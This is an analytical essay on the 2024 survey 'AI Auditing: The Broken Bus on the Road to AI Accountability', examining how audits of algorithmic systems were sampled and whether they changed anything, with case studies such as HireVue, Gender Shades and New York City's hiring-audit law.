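# "AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability": the 2024 survey, and why audits often fail to change deployed AI

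## What the survey examined and how it sorted AI audits

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone other than the people who built it. Auditors have examined face recognition software, the risk scores that American courts use, hiring tools, welfare algorithms and the image datasets that developers use to train models. The European Union's Digital Services Act and a hiring law in New York City require independent audits of some kind. Finance and healthcare had audits long before AI did, but in AI it is much less clear what happens after an auditor finds a problem.

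*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI audits lead to change. The five authors posted the survey in January 2024 and presented it that spring at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They reviewed 341 academic papers and the work of auditors in six fields outside academia, looking for impact, which they define as a change to the system, its owner or the surrounding institutions, such as an altered algorithm, a fine or a new policy. They concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability that auditors want. What they counted as an audit and where they looked for audits both affect this conclusion, and the second choice is the weaker one.

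### What counts as an audit

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability.

Assessors count as independent if their team or process is separate from the system's development, even if they work for the company that built it. Engineers who test their own model before release are therefore not auditing it, however thorough the tests. Independence can be hard to judge in practice. The computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove worked as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and examined its code and its performance on deliberately biased data. Pymetrics paid for the study, which several of its employees co-authored, and marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter, as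 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini recount in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). Birhane and colleagues cite the study among their examples without discussing whether it meets their own standard of independence.

The survey counted a study as an audit only if it had a specific, named target. This excluded papers in which researchers trained their own model to show how bias could arise. Audits could test a stand-in for a real product. For example, the survey included an audit of Proctorio, which sells exam-monitoring software, that tested OpenCV, the open-source code underneath the product.

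Articulated expectations are the standards against which an audit judges a system. They can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of that of the group with the highest rate. A study that only describes what a video site recommends to whom, with no standard for what it should recommend, would not meet this requirement.

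The accountability condition excludes much academic work on fairness. Birhane and colleagues give the example of Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), an influential paper that works out mathematically what it would mean to treat similar people similarly but doesn't try to hold anyone in particular accountable. An audit's aim can be implicit, though, so readers often have to infer it. This makes accountability the most open to interpretation of the four conditions, and the survey reports no figure for how often two readers agreed.

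Other sources define audits differently. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) ties them mainly to compliance with preset standards, so an auditor could finish the job without anyone facing consequences. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box*, an article about a book on the subject, describes auditing as probing a system from outside, without access to its internals. The pymetrics study would not count as an audit under that definition, because the auditors saw the code. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for forensic DNA software, however, adopts the survey's definition and quotes it in full.

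### Internal and external auditors

The survey classifies an auditor as internal if it has a contract with the target, and external if it has none. Most people do not use the words this way. A consulting firm with its own offices, staff and reputation becomes an internal auditor as soon as the company under examination hires it. The "independent auditors" who check large online platforms under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act also count as internal. Journalists, campaign groups and academics without a contract are external.

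*Who Audits the Auditors?* separates first-party auditors, who are a company's own staff, from second-party auditors, who are contractors, and third-party auditors, who have no contractual tie to the company. Birhane and colleagues combine the first two groups. This hides a real difference, since employees who report bad news risk their careers, while contractors risk losing one client. But the grouping makes sense because in both cases the audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays for the work and has a say in who reads the report. HireVue, another candidate-screening company, put its contractor's final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* notes. External auditors can choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they struggle to get access to the systems, and companies may retaliate.

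Audits also differ in timing. They can take place before deployment (*ex ante*), during a cycle of redesign and limited release (*in media res*), or after a system is in wide use (*ex post*). Auditors with a contract have a better chance of auditing a system early, but the consulting agencies in the survey mostly audited systems that were already running.

### Four stages, and the tools for them

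The authors describe a common sequence of four stages, adding that not every audit goes through all of them.

An audit starts with *harms discovery*, in which the auditor chooses a target, identifies who might be harmed and decides what to measure. Auditors may learn of a possible harm from a tip to a newspaper or from the people affected. Outsiders can get stuck even at this first stage because they may not know that an agency or employer is using an algorithm.

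In the next step, *standards identification*, the auditor says what the system should achieve. There is little agreement on how to do this. Only 7% of the practitioners surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* used a standardised framework for their overall audit.

*Performance analysis*, the measurement step, comes next. It can be statistical or rely on interviews and documents. Its difficulty depends largely on what data and access the auditor can get.

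In the last stage, *communication and advocacy*, the auditor takes the results to people who can act on them, such as the target's managers, a regulator or the public. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes similar stages and adds the stronger requirement that accountability include sanctions.

Most technical work goes into the middle of this sequence. The same five authors showed this in a companion study, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), for which they collected 390 audit tools, including software, checklists and guides, and held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They used seven stages instead of four, because they gave data collection and access to company systems their own stages and split communication from advocacy. Raji had been running a project on open-source audit tools at the Mozilla Foundation, which described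 audits at the time as "surprisingly ad hoc".

They found 184 tools for setting and managing standards, 116 for performance analysis, 43 for harms discovery, 42 for collecting data, 13 for advocacy, 12 for structured access to company data and models, and 2 for communicating results. (A tool can appear under several headings, and a summary table in the same paper has slightly higher counts.) They also found no registry where auditors could file and compare their reports. A later workshop abstract, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, says the catalogue has over 400 tools and lists the same gaps in harms discovery, audit communication and advocacy.

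These numbers support only limited conclusions. Of the 184 standards tools, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, which take little work to produce. An auditor trying to reach a regulator may need a lawyer or a press officer more than software, so a count of two communication tools is weak evidence that auditors communicate badly.

The interviews give more insight into why audits stall. One auditor at a civil society group said that companies let in "usually the people who are willing to say nice things" about their technology. Reddit and Twitter had begun charging heavily for data that auditors relied on. A journalist said that custom programs built to collect data from websites broke all the time. Several interviewees feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law with no clear exemption for public-interest research. In 2021, Facebook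 disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with volunteers' data. However, the interviewees came largely from the authors' professional networks, and 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America, so auditors elsewhere may have different complaints.

### The 341 academic papers

For the survey, Birhane and colleagues gathered academic work from 2018 to 2022 in two ways. One was to go through the proceedings of seven conferences by hand, reading titles and abstracts first and the full paper only when they could not decide from those. The seven were FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), which are the two main venues for this kind of research, plus EAAMO, AAAI, CSCW, IC2S2 and the Web Conference (WWW).

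They then searched two archives, the ACM Digital Library for computing and the ACL Anthology for language technology, for papers with any of six terms in the title: "audit", "accountability", "case study", "bias", "fairness" and "assurance". Three of the terms each returned more than 500 ACM results, and for those they took only the first 500 by the search engine's relevance ranking. After they removed duplicates and incomplete entries, the six ACM lists held 1,385 entries in total. They read the abstracts and kept 103 audit studies from ACM and 6 from ACL.

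The survey's text reports that the hand search produced 237 papers, but its table of sources lists 232, with 55 from FAccT, 40 from AIES and 137 from four other conferences. Only 232 is consistent with the total of 341. CSCW, one of the seven conferences, has no row in the table, so five CSCW papers may have been counted under "other ACM proceedings", which would explain the difference. The authors do not address it. Five papers out of 341 would not change any conclusion, but anyone who reuses the 237 figure should know about the discrepancy.

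The survey sorts the papers into four categories. Product, model or algorithm audits examine a system or the model behind it, such as YouTube's comment moderation. Data audits examine datasets used for training or testing, such as ImageNet. Ecosystem audits cover the people and institutions around a system; in one, researchers held workshops with families and front-line workers affected by child-welfare algorithms. Meta-commentary is writing about auditing itself, including new methods and critiques. The survey places a paper that fits several categories under the best match.

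They also counted words in the 337 abstracts they had. The percentages in their appendix imply the group sizes below.

| Category | Papers with abstracts | Abstracts with "accountability" or "accountable" |
|---|---|---|
| Product, model or algorithm audits | 212 | 29 (13.7%) |
| Data audits | 46 | 4 (8.7%) |
| Ecosystem audits | 15 | 5 (33.3%) |
| Meta-commentary | 64 | 18 (28.1%) |
| All | 337 | 56 (16.6%) |

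Most meta-commentary papers have no named target, so many of them are not audits by the survey's definition. Without those 64 papers, 273 audits remain, and the share that mention accountability falls to 13.9%.

Birhane and colleagues use the word counts to support their view that academic auditors care more about measuring systems than about holding anyone responsible. "Bias" appears in 29.4% of abstracts, well ahead of "accountability". But roughly a third of the sample came from a title search whose terms included "bias", "fairness" and "accountability", which probably raised the counts for all three words. The comparison between ecosystem audits and other audits relies on five of the fifteen ecosystem abstracts. If we treat those fifteen papers as a sample from a larger literature, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 15% to 58%.

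The survey was supposed to include only papers that aimed at accountability, at least implicitly, yet five in six abstracts never use the word. Either the inclusion rule was applied generously, or papers often pursue accountability without using the word in their abstracts. Either way, the counts cannot show whether an audit changed anything, because an abstract is usually finished before the audit's target has had a chance to respond.

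The survey's sample ends in 2022, and only 3 of the 263 papers with author-chosen keywords listed "generative" among them, so the numbers describe auditing before chatbots became its main subject. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI fits into larger systems, suggests that proposals for audits still outnumber applications in at least one part of the field. Of the documents it covers, 65.5% conceptualise or propose an approach instead of applying an existing one.

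### Six fields chosen by hand

Outside academia the authors worked differently. They named six fields, chose organisations to represent each one, and read what those organisations had published.

| Field | Organisations | Material the authors read |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Refugee Law Lab, Citizen Lab, Migration and Technology Monitor, Ada Lovelace Institute, American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | Websites, including 70 ACLU reports and other documents and 47 Ada Lovelace blog posts |
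| Journalism | ProPublica, The Markup | Investigations that the authors picked out from the two sites |
| Government | Information Commissioner's Office (UK), National Institute of Standards and Technology (US) | 48 items from the British regulator, 16 documents from the American standards body |
| Corporate audit reports | Google, Facebook | Reports on Google's celebrity recognition service and on civil rights at Facebook |
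| Law firms | Luminos.Law, Foxglove, AWO | Websites, including 62 AWO blog posts |
| Consulting agencies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Websites |

The authors had to improvise their search. A keyword search of ProPublica for "audit" mostly returned stories about financial audits, so they went through its technology section by hand. This is a sensible way to learn how different auditors work, but a poor basis for comparing their impact, as the survey does when it ranks journalism first.

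The comparison includes every qualifying academic paper the search found, most of them obscure, but outside academia it includes only organisations that Birhane and colleagues themselves describe as prominent. An outlet becomes prominent in AI auditing partly because its audits have had effects, so selecting prominent organisations comes close to selecting for effective audits. Nobody counted the investigations by The Markup that had no effect. The evidence also differs, because campaign groups have every reason to report their successes on their websites, while conference papers are published before their audits have had any effects to report.

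The survey is also inconsistent about time period and subject. ProPublica's best-known AI investigation, of a score that predicts reoffending, dates from 2016, two years before the academic sample begins. The impacts that the appendix credits to the Electronic Frontier Foundation include a class action against the record company Sony BMG and a ruling that software code has free-speech protection, neither of which was an audit of an AI system.

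The survey's academic search did not cover *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS*, or journals in economics and sociology, so it missed some of the strongest academic work. For example, the survey cites Allison Koenecke and colleagues' study of racial disparities in speech recognition as an AI audit, but the study could not be one of the 341 because it was published in *PNAS*.

Selection doesn't explain every difference. The survey also hand-picked consulting agencies for their part in well-known cases, yet found little clear impact from their work, though client confidentiality may hide some of it. The gap between journalists and academics could also be real, since journalism usually reaches more readers than conference papers do. Measuring that gap would require collecting every AI investigation from an outlet and every audit from a conference over the same period, then following both sets for the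 same number of years.

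## Audits that changed a system and audits that did not

Despite the weaknesses in its sample, the survey compares how much impact audits from each field had. It defines impact generously, counting even press coverage of a neglected harm. Birhane and colleagues rank journalism first and say that civil society groups also often had significant impact, usually through the courts. Regulators with enforcement powers could issue fines. It was often unclear what academic audits had changed, and most consultancies published nothing about the effects of their work.

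"AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability" covers audits with very different results. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. An academic audit led the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image recognition, to withdraw it. The US standards agency NIST influenced policy with its guidance on AI risk, but it cannot enforce that guidance, and the survey found no specific impact from any NIST audit.

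The survey credits journalists with some changes on doubtful grounds. One is a 2022 settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a tool called Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts. ProPublica's 2016 investigation covered a different feature, which let advertisers exclude users by race. Piotr Sapiezynski and other academics tested Special Ad Audiences itself, and the survey cites their study elsewhere without connecting it to the settlement. The survey also credits journalists with the abolition of an algorithm that allocated livers for transplant, but one of the two articles it cites, from May 2023, is headlined "An Algorithm Decides Who Gets a Liver Transplant", which suggests that the algorithm was still in use.

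### HireVue hires an auditor

HireVue's software scores job candidates on recorded video interviews and games. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the complaint accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of scoring people with secret, unproven algorithms. EPIC relied heavily on HireVue's public claims, including one that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

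ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. The audit left out custom assessments, which predict things like future sales at a particular employer. ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then worked with HireVue to decide which of the interviewees' concerns were most pressing. The technology news site VentureBeat noted that the report contained no analysis of code or training data.

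Accounts differ on who set this scope. Birhane and colleagues say that HireVue did. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, says in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that the company was open to any type of audit, put no limits on the auditors' access, and was asked by ORCAA for a single use case. But Engler's *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021), which the survey cites for criticism of the audit, says ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations. ORCAA wrote only that it encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case, and O'Neil would not comment to either publication. The two companies probably settled the scope together. HireVue was the client and could have refused any scope it disliked, but the evidence does not fully support the survey's unqualified claim.

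The audit did lead to some changes. ORCAA's report lists 20 remedial steps. Six began before the audit, HireVue had completed four since, five were in progress and five were only planned. One completed step concerned very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. The software had been referring these answers for human review, and analysis prompted by the audit showed that the referral rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue equalised the rate by having the algorithm score short answers too, but ORCAA gave no figures on whether the affected candidates then did better or worse. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's account of all 20 steps without independently checking them.

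HireVue made the result of ORCAA's audit sound broader than it was. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The bracketed name replaced the word "The", which ORCAA had used to refer only to the ready-made assessments it had examined. HireVue also called the use case "representative", although ORCAA had warned that it was not necessarily representative and that its review was "not a comprehensive audit". Engler accused the company of misrepresenting the audit, but HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied this to VentureBeat.

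On the same day, 12 January 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. It had made that decision before the audit, although the survey describes it as something HireVue declared afterwards. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, dates the decision to March 2020, and ORCAA's report confirms that the phase-out began before the audit. Older models kept using facial analysis until their next annual review, so some were still using it when HireVue made the announcement.

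EPIC's complaint came four months before the decision and is a more plausible cause, but HireVue was under other pressure too. According to Engler, a fairness expert on its advisory board had resigned in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis. Parker told VentureBeat that the decision followed negative news coverage and an internal assessment, and acknowledged in WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that public outcry played a part. HireVue also lost little by dropping the feature. Zuloaga told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data added about 0.25% to a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

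I suspect the complaint mattered mainly because it added to the bad publicity around a feature that HireVue hardly needed. The company went on analysing candidates' speech, intonation and behaviour, which also worried EPIC (EPIC, 2021).

### Gender Shades names three companies

The academic audit with the best evidence of impact is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Their test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contained photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

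Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then ran the test again on newer versions and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

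All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. Their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, with most of the improvement for darker-skinned women. Amazon's overall error rate was only 8.7%, so an audit reporting only the average would have missed most of the problem.

This is stronger evidence than the survey has for any other audit, because the audited companies can be compared with two that the first audit did not cover, Amazon and Kairos. Face analysis was improving quickly at the time, and Microsoft might have fixed its software anyway. But if general progress were the whole explanation, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too, and their error rates were still close to those found in the first audit. Both companies could also have read *Gender Shades* when it came out, which suggests that being named in public mattered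 more than the information itself.

The first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos, so we don't know whether they had improved from something even worse. The comparison covers only five companies, and IBM and Microsoft may have been more responsive to criticism than the others. The follow-up used the same benchmark, so some of the gains could come from companies tuning their software to it.

The audit also cannot be separated from its publicity, which was part of the design. Raji, who co-wrote both the follow-up and the survey, told The Markup that the study named companies to spark a public conversation, and that it was "a bit sad that we rely so much on public outcry". Anyone can understand a photograph that software gets wrong, but according to the same article, it is harder to get people excited about bias in an algorithm that sets interest rates.

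The study may have influenced other auditors too. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), NIST had tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did measure them, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

### The Home Office drops its visa algorithm

From 2015 the UK Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications. It rated each applicant red, amber or green, partly by nationality, and officials gave red applications more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the system in court with help from Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases over technology. They argued that the system discriminated by nationality and that this bias reinforced itself, because past refusals made later applicants from the same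 countries look riskier.

In August 2020, before the court heard the case, the Home Office agreed to stop using the algorithm and redesign the process. It did not accept the claimants' arguments, and no judge ruled on them, so the case did not settle whether sorting applicants this way was lawful.

The lawsuit very probably ended the algorithm, since the timing fits and the claimants got exactly what they asked for. It's less clear that an audit was involved. Nobody outside the Home Office had run the algorithm on test cases or measured its error rates, and the department would not disclose which nationalities it treated as risky. The claimants had a legal argument about the system's design and the prospect of a hearing at which the government would have to defend it. Birhane and colleagues count this as auditing because they include document review and legal analysis among the methods. Readers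 who think of an audit as a measurement would credit the change to litigation. The survey's sources for the outcome are announcements by the two organisations that won, and these contain little about the Home Office's own reasons.

### The Clearview fine and the Proctorio lawsuit

Two other impacts reported in the survey don't match their sources. The first is a £17 million fine that the ICO supposedly imposed on Clearview AI, a company that collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a face search engine. The source is a 2021 announcement of the regulator's provisional view, issued before the company had a chance to respond. The final penalty, in May 2022, was about £7.5 million.

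In October 2023 a tribunal overturned the fine on the grounds that Clearview sold only to foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose activities lay beyond the reach of UK data protection law. No fine was therefore in force when the survey came out in January 2024. In October 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the ICO on jurisdiction and sent the case back to the lower tribunal, so nearly four years after the provisional notice, the courts had still not settled whether Clearview owed anything.

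The second is a lawsuit against Proctorio, the exam-monitoring company. The survey says that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, won it for a student, but the title of the source says that the student, Erik Johnson, and Proctorio settled. Johnson had posted excerpts of Proctorio's code online while criticising it, and the company used copyright claims to get the posts taken down. The suit was about those claims, so it didn't concern the quality of the monitoring software either. The case shows what can happen to an outside critic, but it is a poor example of an audit that changed a system.

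These errors don't overturn the survey's general finding, but they show that it sometimes relied on headlines and announcements without following up on what happened next. Each entry in its list of impacts should be checked before the list is used as data.

### What the authors recommend

Birhane and colleagues draw eight lessons for auditors and policymakers. In the first, on power, they think an audit's impact depends heavily on the auditor's relationship with the target and with the people the system affects. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants represented people affected by the visa algorithm and could sue the government. ORCAA consulted groups that represented job candidates, but its client was HireVue, and neither the auditor nor the candidates could force the company to act.

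*AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* also calls for auditors to put more effort into the stages before and after the measurement. *Gender Shades* did this by naming companies. The same study might well have had no effect if it had referred only to "three commercial products."

Two further lessons are to use more varied methods and to recognise the strengths of different kinds of auditor. Academics are often good at statistics but bad at campaigning, and campaign groups may be the reverse, so "The Broken Bus" suggests that they work together. This happened without much planning in the Facebook housing case, where journalists exposed one problem, academics measured a related one, and the government finally forced a change.

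*AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* calls for audits to look beyond the model to the people and institutions around it. It also calls for them to be more specific about their target, their goals and what the auditor wants the target to do. An auditor can do both by investigating broadly and making one precise demand. The Home Office challenge came close to this, since it covered how officials treated the ratings as well as how the algorithm produced them, and the claimants wanted the government to stop using the algorithm. *Gender Shades* was specific but narrow, and its result was equally narrow, because companies made their software more accurate, which doesn't settle whether anyone should use it.

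HireVue's audit is the survey's example of one that was too diffuse. Birhane and colleagues say that critics found it "too high level" to support specific demands, and cite Engler. But Engler complained that the audit was too narrow, because it skipped the assessments that had drawn the most criticism. Both descriptions are fair. The auditor, ORCAA, looked at a small part of the business, and within that part it mostly collected concerns instead of testing the software against a fixed standard. The example shows that an audit can have a small scope and still be too general to support specific demands.

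The survey only partly acknowledges the trade-off between narrow and broad audits. It warns that a narrow focus can hide wider problems, and advises auditors to be highly specific without losing sight of the whole. But studying a whole institution takes longer and costs more than testing one product, and most outside auditors have little money.

The seventh lesson is that timing and auditor type are not the main determinants of impact. The authors think that an audit's goal, target, design, scope and communication can matter much more, because internal and external auditors both face serious obstacles:

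| | Internal auditors | External auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually better, and often before deployment | Often poor, so they may have to test a stand-in |
| Independence | Conflicts of interest, and pressure to narrow the scope | Free to choose the scope and publish |
| Getting results acted on | May fail to convince managers, or be unable to speak publicly | Companies can ignore them or attack their methods |
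| Retaliation | Censorship or reprisals inside the company | More exposed, because they criticise in public |

There are exceptions on access. Regulators and some law firms can legally demand information that other outsiders never see.

Companies have retaliated against both internal and outside auditors. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, according to Raji and colleagues. Companies have also filed civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data, Raji says in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. Some consultants try to protect themselves by turning down work. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, told The Markup that she had refused audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication. In the same article, O'Neil said she most often loses jobs because a company's lawyers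 fear finding a problem they can't fix, since the company could then no longer deny knowing about it.

I find the seventh lesson, that the type of auditor is secondary, only partly convincing. Most of the clear successes in the survey came from external auditors, while consultancies under contract had few. External auditors did not always do better, since academics are mostly external and their impact was often unclear, and the corporate audit reports in the survey did lead to some reforms. But the factors ranked above auditor type are not independent of it, because a contract often decides what the auditor may look at and who gets to read the result. Showing that type is secondary would require comparing internal and external audits with similar goals and publicity, and the survey has no such comparison.

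Some harms are out of reach for any audit. "The Broken Bus" mentions the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power, neither of which an auditor can fix by finding errors in a model. Raji and colleagues note, for example, that Clearview advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a test method from the ACLU. Even if that were true, it would not address the main objection to Clearview, which is that it took people's photographs without asking.

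## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software

HireVue chose to hire an auditor, but since July 2023 the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has barred employers in the city from using certain kinds of hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, called this one of the first laws in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system.

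The law is a useful test of why audits fail because it rules out one explanation, that companies can decline them. Most researchers who have studied the law think it has failed too, although the low number of published audits makes the evidence of widespread law-breaking look stronger than it is.

### What employers have to do

The city council passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, then went through two rounds of rule-making and several delays. The law covers any "automated employment decision tool", which the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) defines as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to make predictions or classifications about candidates, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The law applies to screening at any stage of hiring or promotion,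 but not to searching a bank of résumés for people to invite, because those people have not applied for a job.

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "substantially". Under the city's rules, a tool meets the test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that ranks candidates half by a software score and half by a recruiter's rating could therefore argue that the law doesn't apply, while one that gives the same software's score 60% of the weight would need an audit.

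The auditor can be anyone who exercises objective and impartial judgement, except people who work for the employer or the software vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit has been done. Whether the vendor or the employer commissions it, the auditor's client has a stake in the result, so the survey would class these auditors as internal.

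Employers must publish a summary of the latest audit on their website, or link to one. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's results, and the number of applicants the auditor could not classify. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must include instructions for requesting an accommodation under other laws, such as disability law, but candidates have no general right to have a human assess them instead.

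Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, which makes a large difference to the fines for a company that receives thousands of applications.

The law doesn't set a passing score for audits. An employer whose audit reveals a large gap between groups can publish the figures and keep using the tool, and the department's guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. Federal, state and city bans on discrimination still apply, but other bodies enforce them.

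### How the impact ratio works

The main number in each audit is the *impact ratio*. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

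That is the threshold of the four-fifths rule. US agencies may scrutinize an employer with a ratio below 0.8, but the rule is not the legal standard. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb", and an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still break discrimination law.

The calculation depends on knowing who the applicants are. Suppose another 50 people applied without recording their sex, and 20 of them advanced. The audit would still report a ratio of 0.8, because it leaves them out. The true figure could be quite different:

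| Who the 50 were | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 (women) |
| The 20 who advanced were men, the other 30 women | 70 of 120 | 40 of 130 | 0.53 (women) |
| The 20 who advanced were women, the other 30 men | 50 of 130 | 60 of 120 | 0.77 (men) |

Both extremes are unlikely, but the published ratio doesn't rule them out. Auditors can't fill in missing data by guessing people's sex or race from their names, because the city forbids inferred data.

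When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. This count can miss disparities in who the employer picks. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.25, and the required figures would not show it.

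### Counting the employers who complied

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job seeker would. About five months after enforcement began, they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The study does not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Researchers can count the employers who visibly comply but cannot say how many of the rest are violating the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." An employer may use no tool of the kind the law covers, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have sent its notices by email, or put its audit somewhere the students didn't find. It may also never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and decided to keep it private.

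A company with an embarrassing audit might sensibly risk the fine rather than publish the results. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Publishing a bad ratio could help someone bring such a lawsuit, and no federal agency has promised leniency to employers who publish.

Gerchick and colleagues report that Wright's team had 13 unique reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. These data can't show whether the tools are mostly fair by this measure or whether employers with worse results did not publish.

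### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. Because there was no central register, the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers replaced the old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to archive copies as they went. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and, where the report named it, one type of job.

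In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the 96% figure from the earlier study because each audit contains many ratios, one for each sex, race and combination of the two. The earlier reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so if 4% of ratios fall below 0.8, that is more than one per report on average.

Missing data was a bigger problem than low ratios. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unclassified applicants far outnumbered the classified ones. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated a range for each group's selection rate. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unclassified, the rate lies between

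*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

They then divided both ends by the rate of the most-selected group. For the women in the example above, with 50 people unclassified, this gives impact ratios from 0.53 to 1.2. (The method keeps the men's rate fixed, so it isn't a strict limit. The worst case in the table is very slightly lower, at 0.527 against 0.533.)

Where the researchers could calculate a range for a published ratio, the lower end fell below 0.8 in 70% of cases. That figure is best read as a measure of how much is unknown, since it assumes that every unclassified applicant belongs to the group being examined. It dropped to 28% when the researchers assumed that unclassified applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, and neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

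The data behind the audits had other weaknesses. The law lets auditors use artificial test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. The city set no requirements for such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results did not measure how the tool treats people. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

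Auditors may also pool real data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time, but applicants usually can't tell how much of the data came from the company they are applying to. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results from the same analyses. This may be legal, but employers set different cut-off scores, so a pooled figure can hide a problem at one of them.

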